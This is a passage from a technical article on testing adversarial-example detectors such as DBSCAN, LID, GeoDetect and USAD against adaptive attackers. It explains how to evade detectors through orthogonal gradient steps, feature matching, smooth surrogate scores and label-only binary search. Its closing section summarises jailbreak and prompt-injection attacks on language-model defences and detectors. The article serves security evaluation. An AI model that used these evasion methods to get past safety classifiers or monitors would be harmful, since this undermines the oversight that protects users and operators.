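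The orthogonal method avoids most of this zigzagging by removing the part of each step that would affect the other goal. Raising u alone is the quickest way to fool the classifier, but it also raises the detection score. Raising u and v together leaves the score at 0, so the orthogonal method moves along the diagonal and succeeds after 15 steps. In a real network, the gradients change from place to place, so each step still affects the other goal slightly.

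### Four detectors that failed

Bryniarski and colleagues used these methods to attack four detectors, with full access to each detector and its classifier. In every case they reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% and the detector's AUC below 0.5.

One of the four, the honeypot defence, resembles the tight-cluster rule. It trains the classifier to contain hidden patterns that an attack is likely to find first. The detector flags any input whose features point in nearly the same direction as those of a hidden pattern. Against FGSM, the one-step attack, it achieved an AUC of 0.994 on CIFAR-10.

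The honeypot's designers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time when each pixel could change by up to 0.01 of its range. Under the same limit, at a 5% false positive rate, the orthogonal attack succeeded on every image and the selective attack on 99.8%. Even when the detector flagged half of all normal images, the orthogonal attack succeeded 93% of the time and the selective attack 50.5%. The honeypot's designers confirmed that the images evaded their detector.

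The other three detectors look for unusual activity in the classifier's layers, inconsistent sensitivity to changes, and statistical traces like those left by messages hidden in images. None of the four measures how far an input is from its neighbours, so the results don't directly show how well a detector that does would perform. But they show that the same detector can stop nearly all of one team's attacks and almost none of another's.

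In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) used the selective and orthogonal attacks to generate inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector, then trained only the detector on them. They report large improvements on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet, and note that only a few earlier detector studies had used either attack.

### GeoDetect and its random reference batch

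*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) applied neighbour-based scores to models that link images and text. One such model, CLIP, gives an image and a fitting caption similar embeddings, so it can find the right caption for a photograph or classify an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Two other models in the study, ALBEF and TCL, also combine the image and text embeddings into a single embedding.

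GeoDetect compares each image with a random batch of clean ones, usually 128 for CLIP and 64 for ALBEF and TCL. Its k-NN score is the average distance to the 10 nearest images in the batch, and a high score suggests an adversarial image. Its other main score is LID, the estimate of local dimension that Ma and colleagues used to detect attacks in 2018. As in their detector, a logistic regression combines the values from several layers. The study also tests kernel density and the Mahalanobis distance.

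These scores are less local than one would expect from their names, because the batch is small and random. If its 128 images are drawn from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the batch has only about a 12% chance of containing any image of the input's class. For LID on CLIP, the "neighbours" are the nearest 100 of the 128. The scores therefore mostly measure how an image relates to images in general. They also depend on the batch being free of attacks and similar to the images the system normally receives.

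Hasanebrahimi and colleagues support the approach with a theorem that an embedding's average distance to a random clean embedding increases if an attack pushes it far enough off the manifold of clean embeddings. But the stated conditions don't seem sufficient. For example, two random points on a circle of radius 1 are 1.27 apart on average. Moving one of them to the centre, which is well off the circle, reduces that distance to 1.

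One of their own results contradicts the prediction. Against attacks on the image embedding, k-NN had AUCs of at least 0.96 on two caption-matching datasets, Flickr30k and COCO. Against an attack on the fused embedding, its AUC on Flickr30k was 0.55 for ALBEF and 0.33 for TCL, where the attacked images tended to be closer to their clean neighbours than unaltered images were. This fixed attack was not designed to evade k-NN but did so anyway, probably because k-NN uses only the output of the image encoder.

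### GeoDetect under adaptive attack

In the first adaptive attack, the attacker knows the model and the detection score but not which clean images the detector will use as its reference batch. The attacker therefore computes the score on a different batch and subtracts 0.1 times that score from the main objective. The table shows AUCs before and after this change for attacks on the image embedding.

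| Model | k-NN, Flickr30k | k-NN, COCO | LID, Flickr30k | LID, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a convolutional network | 1.00 → 0.68 | 1.00 → 0.74 | 0.98 → 0.84 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 1.00 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 0.68 | 0.99 → 0.32 | 1.00 → 0.84 |
| ALBEF | 1.00 → 0.51 | 0.99 → 0.72 | 0.95 → 0.72 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| TCL | 0.96 → 0.51 | 0.98 → 0.74 | 0.91 → 0.77 | 0.89 → 0.89 |

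Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect "remains robust". This is hard to accept for k-NN, whose detection fell to chance level on two of the four models on Flickr30k. The conclusion fits LID on COCO better, but on Flickr30k, attacked images had more normal LID scores than clean ones for one version of CLIP.

LID's better results may be partly due to a weak attack. The attack gave both scores the same weight, 0.1, although distances and dimension estimates are on different scales. For CLIP, it also appears to have lowered an LID computed from 20 neighbours, while the detector used 100. The fixed attacks ran for only 10 steps, and if the adaptive ones did too, they had few steps in which to adjust as the image's neighbours changed.

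For the fused embedding, LID's AUC on Flickr30k rose under the adaptive attack, from 0.74 to 0.90 for ALBEF and from 0.85 to 0.92 for TCL. This is a warning sign, because an attacker who knows the detector can always use the fixed attack instead, so that knowledge should never make detection easier. The lower figures are the fairer estimate for those cases.

The second adaptive attack uses the selective method, which alternates between targeting the model and the detector. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues consider it stronger than the first and describe GeoDetect as robust to it. They also called GeoDetect robust to the first attack, even though k-NN's AUC fell to about 0.5 in some cases, so readers can infer little from the word "robust" alone about how many attacks the detector would catch. No outside team appears to have published an attack on GeoDetect.

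### Testing a group of inputs

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) gives a reason to doubt strong claims about detectors that judge one input at a time. A robust detector can, in principle, be turned into a robust but inefficient classifier. The claimed results for 12 of the 14 detectors examined would imply a classifier far more robust than any known at the time.

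*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, June 2026) avoids this difficulty by testing whether a whole group of inputs differs from clean data, which is an easier question. It combines two measures computed from the classifier's features.

The first, the variance discrepancy, compares how spread out the two groups are. The similarity of two inputs at distance d is exp(−d²/b²), where b is a bandwidth, and the spread of a group is

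V = 1 − average similarity between two different members

With b at 1, points at 0, 0.5 and 1 have a spread of 0.36, while points at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 have a spread of 0.02. The discrepancy is the squared difference between V for the clean group and V for the new one. It rises if the new inputs are more scattered or more tightly packed than the clean ones, so it covers both alarm rules. It doesn't change if the whole group moves together.

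The second measure tests how stable each input is under faint random noise, which MANDA's boundary score also uses. USAD adds this noise to each input 200 times, records how the input's features vary together, and compares these patterns between the two groups.

To set the alarm threshold, USAD pools the clean and new inputs and reshuffles them into two groups 100 times. It raises an alarm if the difference between the original two groups is larger than 95% of the reshuffled differences. This gives a false positive rate of at most about 5% per group, provided that normal inputs come from the same distribution as the clean reference set. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs, the variance measure flagged 9.8% of unattacked groups and the stability measure flagged 7.8%.

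At a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector that judges 1,000 normal inputs one at a time would raise about 50 false alarms, while USAD would raise about one if it tested them in groups of 50. Weak evidence can also add up across a group. But an alarm doesn't show which of the 50 inputs are adversarial, although Zhou and colleagues suggest ways to rank them.

Grouping inputs also makes it easy for an attacker to hide adversarial inputs among clean ones. The next table shows how often USAD raised an alarm when only some of the inputs were adversarial. The adversarial inputs came from fixed PGD attacks with changes of up to 8/255.

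| Adversarial share | Groups of 50 | Groups of 200 | Groups of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

A group of 50 inputs with one adversarial input raised no more alarms than normal traffic would. An attacker who needs only an occasional success can therefore mix attacks with ordinary queries, without lowering any detection score. Larger groups helped only up to a point, partly because the clean reference set stayed at 100 images. Zhou and colleagues estimate that when the adversarial share halves, detection requires about four times as many inputs in the clean and new groups combined.

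### USAD under adaptive attack

The main adaptive test uses CIFAR-10 and groups made up entirely of adversarial images, with changes of up to 4/255. The attacker has full access to the classifier and the detector. The attack raises the classifier's loss and lowers whichever measure it targets.

| Images per group | Variance measure, fixed → adaptive | Stability measure, fixed → adaptive | USAD, fixed → adaptive |
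|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% → 19% | 49% → 39% | 100% → 82% |
| 30 | 100% → 42% | 96% → 77% | 100% → 100% |
| 50 | 100% → 61% | 100% → 91% | 100% → 100% |

The variance measure, which comes closest to a density score, was much easier to evade than the other measure. Combining the two made evasion far harder than using either alone, which could be because it is difficult for an attack to satisfy both at once.

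It could also mean that the attack was too short to do so. Zhou and colleagues gave their iterative attacks 5 steps, each a fifth of the allowed change. Ignoring any random starting offset, a pixel can reach its limit only if all five steps push it in the same direction. An attack with so few steps can hardly fool the classifier first and then repair its detection score. The printed objective has no adjustable weight between these two goals, so the test did not cover different balances.

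USAD did worse against a longer adaptive attack in the same paper, catching only 44.8% of the groups of 50, compared with 100% in the main adaptive test. The longer attack used the C&W method, with 200 steps per image and a term for evading the detector. It also made much smaller changes, so the number of steps was not the only difference. The mean total size of its changes was 0.072, whereas a limit of 4/255 per colour value allows up to 0.87. Like the main test, it used only one setting of the weights.

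USAD did better there than the 2024 perturbation-forgery detector, which judges single images and caught none of those made to evade it. USAD's detection rate is 44.8% per group, but the chance of at least one alarm can be higher if an attacker has to send many groups. If results for different groups are independent, five attacked groups would trigger at least one alarm 95% of the time, though five normal groups would do so 23% of the time.

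On ImageNet, USAD caught 99.4% of groups of 50 under fixed PGD with changes of up to 4/255, but only 21.7% with changes of up to 1/255. Zhou and colleagues also describe an adaptive attack on ImageNet but report adaptive detection rates only for CIFAR-10. As with GeoDetect, no other team seems to have published an attack on USAD.

### Adversarial inputs that form their own clusters

An earlier study challenges the assumption, shared by GeoDetect and USAD, that attacks push inputs away from clean data. In *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020) trained a network to gather the features of each MNIST digit around a fixed centre, then attacked it and plotted the features in two dimensions. The adversarial digits formed their own clusters rather than scattering around the edges of the normal ones, and these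 clusters overlapped the normal clusters of the digits they imitated. The overlap also appeared in an ordinary classifier and in three existing detectors, including LID.

The overlap arises partly because the attack on the first network explicitly moved each digit's features towards the centre of the wrong class. Two-dimensional plots of this kind can also distort distances. But an attacker could use such an attack, and DBSCAN would probably merge the resulting inputs with the normal cluster.

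Joe and colleagues responded by training the network to put adversarial inputs in a separate cluster. In each round, they attack the current network, assign the images that fool it to this extra cluster, and give the rest their original label. They then train the network to move every image towards its assigned centre. After training, the network labels an image by its nearest normal centre and flags it if that centre is too far away. They set the distance limit for each class to give a 1% false positive rate.

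This design makes the adaptive test easier to trust because the same distance determines both the label and the alarm. An attacker only has to bring an image close enough to a wrong centre, without balancing conflicting goals.

The test was also the most thorough of the three. The attacker had full access and took 1,000 steps, after which more steps made little difference. Joe and colleagues tried several step sizes, four ways of limiting the change, and attacks with and without a chosen target. They also ran attacks without access to the network's internals. The table shows the share of images that fooled the classifier and passed the detector under the most successful full-access attack.

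| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adversarial cluster | 51% | 72% |
| Similar training without the extra cluster | 85% | 94% |
| Standard adversarial training, flagging uncertain answers | 94% | 98% |
| LID | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | not tested | 100% |

The extra cluster helped, but the best attack still got past the defence on most images. Most of the defence's advantage came against attacks whose changes were larger than those used in training or limited in a different way. Untargeted CIFAR-10 attacks that stayed within the training limit of 0.03 per colour value succeeded on 40% of images, compared with 44% against standard adversarial training and 40% against TRADES, a variant of it. The network classified only 84% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with a reported 98% for an undefended one.

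An outside team repeated an adaptive test of LID, which is rare. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack had failed on every image against their full detector. Joe and colleagues' attack, using the original code and pretrained models, succeeded on nearly all images in the worst case. GeoDetect applies LID to different models, so its results need not fall as far. But its AUCs of 0.84 to 0.93 on COCO came from a much less extensive test, and a longer attack with several weights could well lower them.

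## How to test a detector against an attacker who knows it

A weak adaptive attack can make a detector look safe, as the first adaptive attack on LID did. Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen defences published at leading conferences using only methods that were already well known.

A test of a DBSCAN detector can follow four steps: stating what the attacker knows, fixing the alarm threshold on normal data, attacking the model and the detector together, and plotting the outcome against the strength of the attack.

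### What the attacker knows and can change

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of knowledge an attacker can have about a detector. An attacker with zero knowledge knows the model but not the detector. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and the features it uses, but has to estimate the rest. An attacker with perfect knowledge also knows the detector's settings and training data.

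For DBSCAN, an attacker with perfect knowledge knows the network that computes the features, the stored points, eps, minPts and the rule for judging new inputs. As the five-point example showed, the same input can pass under one rule and raise an alarm under another. An attacker with limited knowledge would collect similar data and cluster it.

It makes sense to start with an attacker who knows everything about the detector. A detector that passes this test does not depend on secrecy, and repeating the test with an attacker who knows less shows how much secrecy helps. The tester has to state what the attacker can change, which is usually limited by perturbation size for images and by a list of changeable features for network traffic. If the detector clusters recent inputs, the attacker can also add points to the data, so the test should include attempts to merge clusters.

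### Fixing the threshold on normal data

The tester needs three separate sets of normal inputs: one to cluster, one to set the threshold and one to measure the false positive rate. The share of the first set that clustering labels as noise can't replace the measurement on the third, because the points in the first set, unlike new inputs, helped form the clusters.

A simple method is to use the distance to the nearest core point as the detection score. To get a false positive rate of 1%, the tester computes this distance for every input in the second set and chooses a threshold that 99% of the distances fall below. This threshold replaces eps in the alarm rule, but eps still determines the clusters.

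Confirming a very low false positive rate takes a lot of data. If a detector raises no false alarms on n normal inputs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 can therefore show at best that the rate is below about 0.03%, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 images with no false alarms.

The designer then has to keep the detector fixed. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, and compare a final adaptive attack to the test data in ordinary machine learning. If the designer changes eps to stop that attack, they have to test the changed detector against a new adaptive attack.

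### Attacking the model and the detector together

An attack succeeds only if the model misclassifies an input and the detector accepts it. Suppose cats lie at 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 on a line, dogs lie at 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3, and the classifier labels anything above 1.65 a dog. With eps 0.15 and minPts 3, the core points are 1.1, 1.2, 2.1 and 2.2. A detector that accepts inputs within eps of a core point accepts everything from 0.95 to 1.35 and from 1.95 to 2.35.

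A fixed attack that makes the smallest possible change moves the cat at 1.2 to just above 1.65. The altered input fools the classifier but lies in the gap between the clusters, so the detector flags it. An adaptive attack continues to 1.95 and fools both.

With real networks, the attacker has to turn these two goals into something that an algorithm can optimise. The options include a weighted sum and the orthogonal gradient steps of Bryniarski and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues add that the objective should be consistent, meaning that a higher value always brings the attack closer to success.

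Even a careful test can waste part of the attack's allowed change to an image on detectors that don't affect the result. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested had a separate detector for each class, and they at first expected it to hold up. Its designers' attack fooled the classifier and then raised the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes, although an image only has to satisfy the detector for the class that the classifier chose. Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed at one wrong class at a time and kept the best result for each image. At a 5% false positive rate, the share of CIFAR-10 images on which the defence held fell from 30% to 11%. For a second version of the defence, it fell from 55% to 37%.

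Neither figure reached zero. Tramèr and colleagues think both were close to the defence's true robustness, partly because doubling the number of steps and starting from ten random points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

An attacker can often replace the two goals with one, which is to change the original input until its features match those of a normal input from another class. If the match is close enough, both the classifier and any detector that uses those features should treat the altered input like the normal one. Against DBSCAN, the natural target is a core point of the wrong class. In the example, a cat that moves towards the dog at 2.1 passes both checks once it reaches 1.95.

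*The Odds Are Odd* describes a 2019 detector that checks how much adding random noise to an image changes a model's class scores, and reports a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues matched the class scores of each altered image to those of a normal image from another class, and the rate fell to 17%. A version of the detector with ten sources of noise caught only 10%. When they also averaged over the noise during the attack, the rate fell to 0%, and the classifier was wrong every time.

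Tramèr and colleagues also attacked the generative classifiers of Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues' own adaptive attack had fooled the classifier and evaded the detector on at most 22% of MNIST images at any one setting. A feature-matching attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image with changes of up to 8/255. On MNIST, the attacks succeeded 90% of the time, and 100% after Tramèr and colleagues removed the model's randomness. The MNIST results suggest that 22% was too low, though they aren't directly comparable, because Tramèr and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 instead of 0.2 and attacked a different version of the detector.

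### Substitutes for DBSCAN's missing gradient

Gradient attacks calculate how a small change to the input would affect the score, but such a change usually doesn't affect DBSCAN's label. In the example, inputs at 1.80 and 1.81 are both labeled noise, and the label changes only at 1.95. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the attack can't use it to choose which way to move the input.

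The best substitute is a smooth score that leads to the same decisions. For a detector that accepts inputs within eps of a core point, that score is

s(x) = min ‖φ(x) − c‖ − eps

where φ(x) is the list of features and the minimum runs over all core points c. The detector raises an alarm exactly when s is above zero. At 1.80, the nearest core point is 2.1, so s is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15. At 1.81 it is 0.14, which shows the attacker that the input is moving the right way. In a neural network, the attack can carry this information back through the layers to the pixels. If the detector accepts inputs near any clustered point, border points simply join the list of possible c.

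Re-clustering looks harder to attack, because a new input can change the status of old points. For a single new input, though, there is still an exact score. The input avoids the noise label in two cases: if it lies within eps of a stored point that needs at most one more neighbour to be core, or if it has enough neighbours to be core itself. The score is therefore the smaller of two distances, minus eps:

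- the distance to the nearest stored point whose neighbourhood already holds at least minPts − 1 points, itself included
- the distance to the (minPts − 1)-th nearest stored point

This gives the right answer for the input at 1.42 in the original example. The point at 1.3 already has two points in its neighbourhood and lies 0.12 away, so the score is −0.03 and the input passes.

Some detectors have no exact smooth score. SpaNN, for example, counts clusters of neurons that exceed a hard threshold. A tester can run the real detector for its output and use a smooth approximation only to choose the direction of each attack step. Tramèr and colleagues warn that this works only if the real function is already almost smooth. The designers of one detector used this method for two parts of a four-part objective, and their attack missed weaknesses that a much simpler search found.

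The detector rejected images that were either too sensitive to noise or too hard to push across a class boundary. Tramèr and colleagues first made an image that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, then moved it back towards the original. They did this by repeatedly halving the interval between the two images, using only the detector's answers to decide which half to keep. On CIFAR-10, the resulting images reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, and the detector rejected none of them.

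The same idea works on a DBSCAN label. In the cat and dog example, the attacker knows that the detector accepts the dog at 2.1, and repeatedly halves the interval between the cat at 1.2 and the dog. The detector flags 1.65 and 1.875 but accepts 1.9875, and after ten queries the attacker has located the edge at 1.95 to within 0.001. With real images, the attacker can start with the straight line between two inputs but also has to search in other directions.

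An attacker can find which direction to move an input by adding random noise to it many times and recording how often the noisy copies pass the detector. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, about 16% of the copies pass when the input is at 1.90 and 27% when it is at 1.92, so 1.92 is the better position. At 1.65 practically none pass and the method gives no information, so it helps to start from an input that the detector accepts.

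Tramèr and colleagues used a related form of averaging to attack a network designed to have useless gradients. The network's outputs stayed nearly constant over small changes to the input and then jumped. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 random nearby points at each step reduced the accuracy of the network's stronger version from a reported 50% to 0.16%. With DBSCAN, the tester would have to average the labels instead of the gradients, because the gradient is also zero at the nearby points.

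A tester can also attack a copy of the system and hope that the resulting inputs transfer to the original. Tramèr and colleagues consider this a weak test, because the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A detector that passes it may still fail against a direct attack.

### Plotting the outcome against attack strength

A result at one perturbation limit is a poor measure of how much protection a detector gives. The table shows what happens to the four cats as the limit rises. The fixed attack makes the smallest change that fools the classifier.

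| Limit on the change | Cats that the classifier gets wrong, fixed attack | Fixed attack gets past both | Adaptive attack gets past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The detector looks perfect at every limit when tested only with the fixed attack. Against the adaptive attack, it helps only by forcing the attacker to change each cat by an extra 0.30. On a real system, the tester should plot the detection rate, the model's accuracy and the share of inputs that get past both the detector and the model. The number of steps or queries is another useful measure of the attack's strength.

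The plot also helps catch broken tests. With a large enough limit, the success rate should approach 100%. If it levels off earlier, the search is probably stuck, as in the first adaptive attack on LID. One defence had a reported accuracy of almost 40% when attackers could change every pixel by half its range. At that limit, an attacker can turn every image the same flat grey, so Tramèr and colleagues took the figure as a sign that the attack was failing. They then cut the defence's CIFAR-10 accuracy at a much smaller limit, 0.031, from a reported 57% to under 5%.

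Testing with zero perturbation can also reveal a weakness in a randomised defence. Li and colleagues' MNIST classifier got 5% to 10% of unaltered images wrong on any given try, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

Another warning sign is an adaptive attack that does little better than a fixed one. One defence mixes each image with others before classifying it. Its designers reported 63% accuracy under a fixed attack and about 57% under an adaptive one. Tramèr and colleagues included the mixing in each step of their attack and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the model without the defence.

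The attack should also run for enough steps that adding more makes no difference. Several of the thirteen teams had stopped far too early, in one case after ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues do not think that software can automate the whole test, because for any particular attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack, a popular set of automated attacks, only partly succeeded against two defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

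### Why the detection rate alone misleads

The table gives the attacker's success rate, which is the share of inputs that fool the model multiplied by the share of those that the detector misses. An attacker who evades the detector more often can therefore have a higher success rate even while fooling the model less often.

| Inputs that fool the model | Detection rate among those | Inputs that get past both |
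|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 20% | 48% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% |

The attacker in the second row fools the model a third less often than the one in the first, but succeeds almost eleven times as often. The attacker in the third row has the lowest detection rate but succeeds only 9% of the time because it rarely fools the model.

The detection rate also depends on which inputs the tester counts. Suppose the detector in the second row flags 95% of the altered inputs that fail to fool the model. Out of 100 altered inputs, it then catches 12 of the 60 that fool the model and 38 of the 40 that don't. A tester who counts all 100 would report a detection rate of 50% instead of 20%, although the attacker still succeeds 48 times.

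Even a high detection rate may be of little use if attacks are rare. Imagine a system that receives a million inputs, of which 100 are adversarial. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate produces these alarms:

- 95 alarms for adversarial inputs, which is 95% of 100
- 9,999 alarms for normal inputs, which is 1% of 999,900

Of the 10,094 alarms, only 95 (fewer than 1%) are real attacks, and a person who spends a minute on each alarm needs 168 hours to check them all. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, or one in 10,500 normal inputs. Most detectors tested in the literature set their thresholds at a false positive rate of 1% or 5%, and many published test sets are too small to confirm a rate of 0.01%.

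### How a robust detector yields a robust classifier

Florian Tramèr's proof in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* offers a way to check claims about a detector without attacking it. A system is robust to distance d on an input x if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every other input within d of x. Tramèr proved that anyone with such a system can build a classifier that is robust to distance d/2 and never rejects an input.

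The new classifier works as follows. An attacker has moved x to x̂, which is at most d/2 away.

1. Run the original system on x̂. If it accepts x̂, return its label. This label is correct, because x̂ is well within d of x.
2. If the system rejects x̂, search all inputs within d/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts. There is always at least one, because x itself is that close and the system accepts it.
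3. Return the label of whichever accepted input the search finds. That input is at most d/2 from x̂, which is at most d/2 from x, so it lies within d of x. The system labels every accepted input in that range correctly, so this label is correct too.

In the cat and dog example, the system is robust to a distance of 0.7 for the cat at 1.2, because the nearest accepted dog is at 1.95. If an attacker moves the cat by 0.35, to 1.55, the detector rejects it. The search then covers 1.2 to 1.9 and finds accepted inputs only between 1.2 and 1.35, all of them cats. If the attacker moves the cat by 0.45, to 1.65, the search covers 1.3 to 2.0 and may find a dog. This is why the proof guarantees robustness to only half that distance of 0.7.

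No real system is robust on every input, but the new classifier can fail only on inputs where the original system also fails. Its robust accuracy at half the distance is therefore at least as high as the original's at the full distance.

Turning the detector into a classifier requires a search that is far too slow to run. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so if each can move by up to 4 steps in either direction, there are 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, images to check. Tramèr argues that the classifier would still be a surprising achievement, because it needs no more training data than the detector and some evidence suggests that data, rather than computing power, limits robust classifiers. Whether unlimited computing would help is an open question, so an implausibly strong claim for a detector is suspect but not refuted.

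Conversely, a classifier that is robust to perturbations of up to d/2 can be turned into a slow detector that is robust up to d. The detector rejects an input if any other input within d/2 of it gets a different label, so it may reject more normal inputs. The best defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the predicted relationship. On CIFAR-10, a classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at 8/255.

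### Checking published claims against the proof

Tramèr applied the result to 14 published detectors. For each, he estimated a lower limit on the claimed robust accuracy by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For one detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10, which implies a claimed robust accuracy of at least 56%. He then compared this with the best known classifier at half the distance, which had a robust accuracy of only 10%.

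The next table includes three detectors related to those in earlier experiments and the noise-based detector that Tramèr and colleagues had broken. Distances marked "total" measure the whole change to an image, and the others are the most that each colour value may change.

| Detector | Data set | Distance d | Accuracy implied by the claim | Best classifier at d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 total | at least 43% | 36% |
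| LID (Ma and colleagues) | MNIST | 4.2 total | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| *The Odds Are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Tramèr attributes the twelve implausible claims mainly to inadequate tests, since most designers had used only fixed attacks and others probably used weak adaptive ones. A claim can also fail the check for a more basic reason, as when one team reported robustness on MNIST to changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class.

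Passing the check is not evidence that a detector is robust. *The Odds Are Odd* was one of the two detectors that passed, even though a good adaptive attack had already reduced its detection rate to 0%.

The check is easy to apply to other detectors. The PixelCNN detector had a 99.7% detection rate at 8/255. If that had been a worst case, and its classifier got 5% of normal images wrong, the implied robust accuracy at 4/255 would have been about 94%. The best classifier at 4/255 reached 79%, which would have been a reason to doubt the 99.7% even before an adaptive attack cut it to 0%.

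The proof covers only some density-based detectors. It requires a measure of distance in which two changes of size d/2 never add up to more than d. The usual measure of a patch's size doesn't have this property, so the proof doesn't apply to patch detectors. The proof also assumes that the system's answer depends only on the input, which is not true if the detector re-clusters its data whenever an input arrives. The calculation needs a false positive rate and a detection rate at the same threshold, which an AUC alone doesn't provide.

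### The same lesson with language models

Newer studies of language models confirm that weak tests overstate security, though they don't measure density-based detectors. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to produce content its designer prohibits, and prompt injections. For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted general search methods to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against one model trained to resist prompt injection, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while the adapted attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

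Four of the defences were detectors that label text as safe or unsafe. The attacker could see whether the detector raised an alarm and its confidence score. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked harmless, so a stricter threshold would also have blocked many normal ones.

Comparing attackers who know about a defence with those who don't helps show how much the defence relies on secrecy. MELON runs a language model twice, the second time without the user's request, and looks for actions that occur both times. An automated attacker with no knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy therefore stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

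Automated attacks may also miss weaknesses. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while more than 500 people in a public competition together succeeded every time. The people had many more chances to find a weakness, but the gap still suggests that testers should also try to break a detector by hand.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Its benchmark, part of the 2026 ICML conference, has 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to manipulate another, for example into revealing a password. The attacker sees the defender's earlier replies, but the defender has no memory of previous attempts.

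| Defender | Attack success in the first round | Attack success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising at round 15, so these figures are not upper limits. Jain and colleagues reported slightly higher figures, 8.3% to 19.0%, in the conference abstract.

The gain came at least partly from feedback rather than extra attempts. In three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without that history also had 15 attempts but won none. A test that sends many unrelated attacks can therefore miss what an attacker would learn from the replies.

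Jain and colleagues also saved successful attacks and replayed them. The replays worked 67.2% of the time against the original defender but only 11.8% against the other two. A new detector may therefore stop most attacks collected against another system merely because they weren't made to beat it, which is a reason to distrust tests that reuse such attacks.

Giving the defender a memory of earlier rounds reduced attack success from 57% to 31% on three scenarios. When the attacker also received instructions tailored to that memory, success fell to 15%. These instructions were evidently a poor adaptive attack, and an attacker could have kept the old ones, so 31% is the fairer estimate of the risk.

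On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of its updated guide to attacks and mitigations, with a focus on AI agents. The draft is open for public comment until December 18. The announcement describes a taxonomy, a glossary and a discussion of mitigation methods, which NIST hopes will inform future standards and practice guides for assessing security. It includes no test procedure.

### Attackers without full access

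Many real attackers lack the perfect knowledge that this test assumes. They can't see a system's parameters, may not know that it has a detector, and will reuse a published attack if it works often enough. A defender who faces mostly such attackers may reasonably care more about fixed attacks than about the worst case. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, as they consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks as one component of a broader defence.

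Attackers with limited access can still improve by trial and error, as they did in the MELON test and in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, where they had no access to the models' parameters. A more realistic test would therefore limit the attacker's queries and hide the stored data, but let the attacker adapt to the detector's outputs. For a DBSCAN detector, the test could report the average number of queries an attacker needs to get an input past both the model and the detector.

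Fixed attacks are still useful for finding failures quickly. If a detector misses them, there is no need for a harder test. LID, for example, caught only 3% of high-confidence images. Fixed attacks also set a baseline that any adaptive attack should beat. Tramèr and colleagues recommend running them as a sanity check and putting the results in an appendix.

A fixed-attack test can also estimate how well a detector would handle copied attacks, if the tested attacks resemble those the system receives. But it is a poor measure of total harm if even a few attackers adapt. Suppose 90 of 100 attacks are fixed and succeed 4.5% of the time, as in the first row of the earlier table, and 10 are adaptive and succeed 48% of the time, as in the second row. On average, about 4 of the fixed attacks and 5 of the adaptive ones would succeed. The adaptive share may also grow, because attackers can copy one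 another's successful methods.
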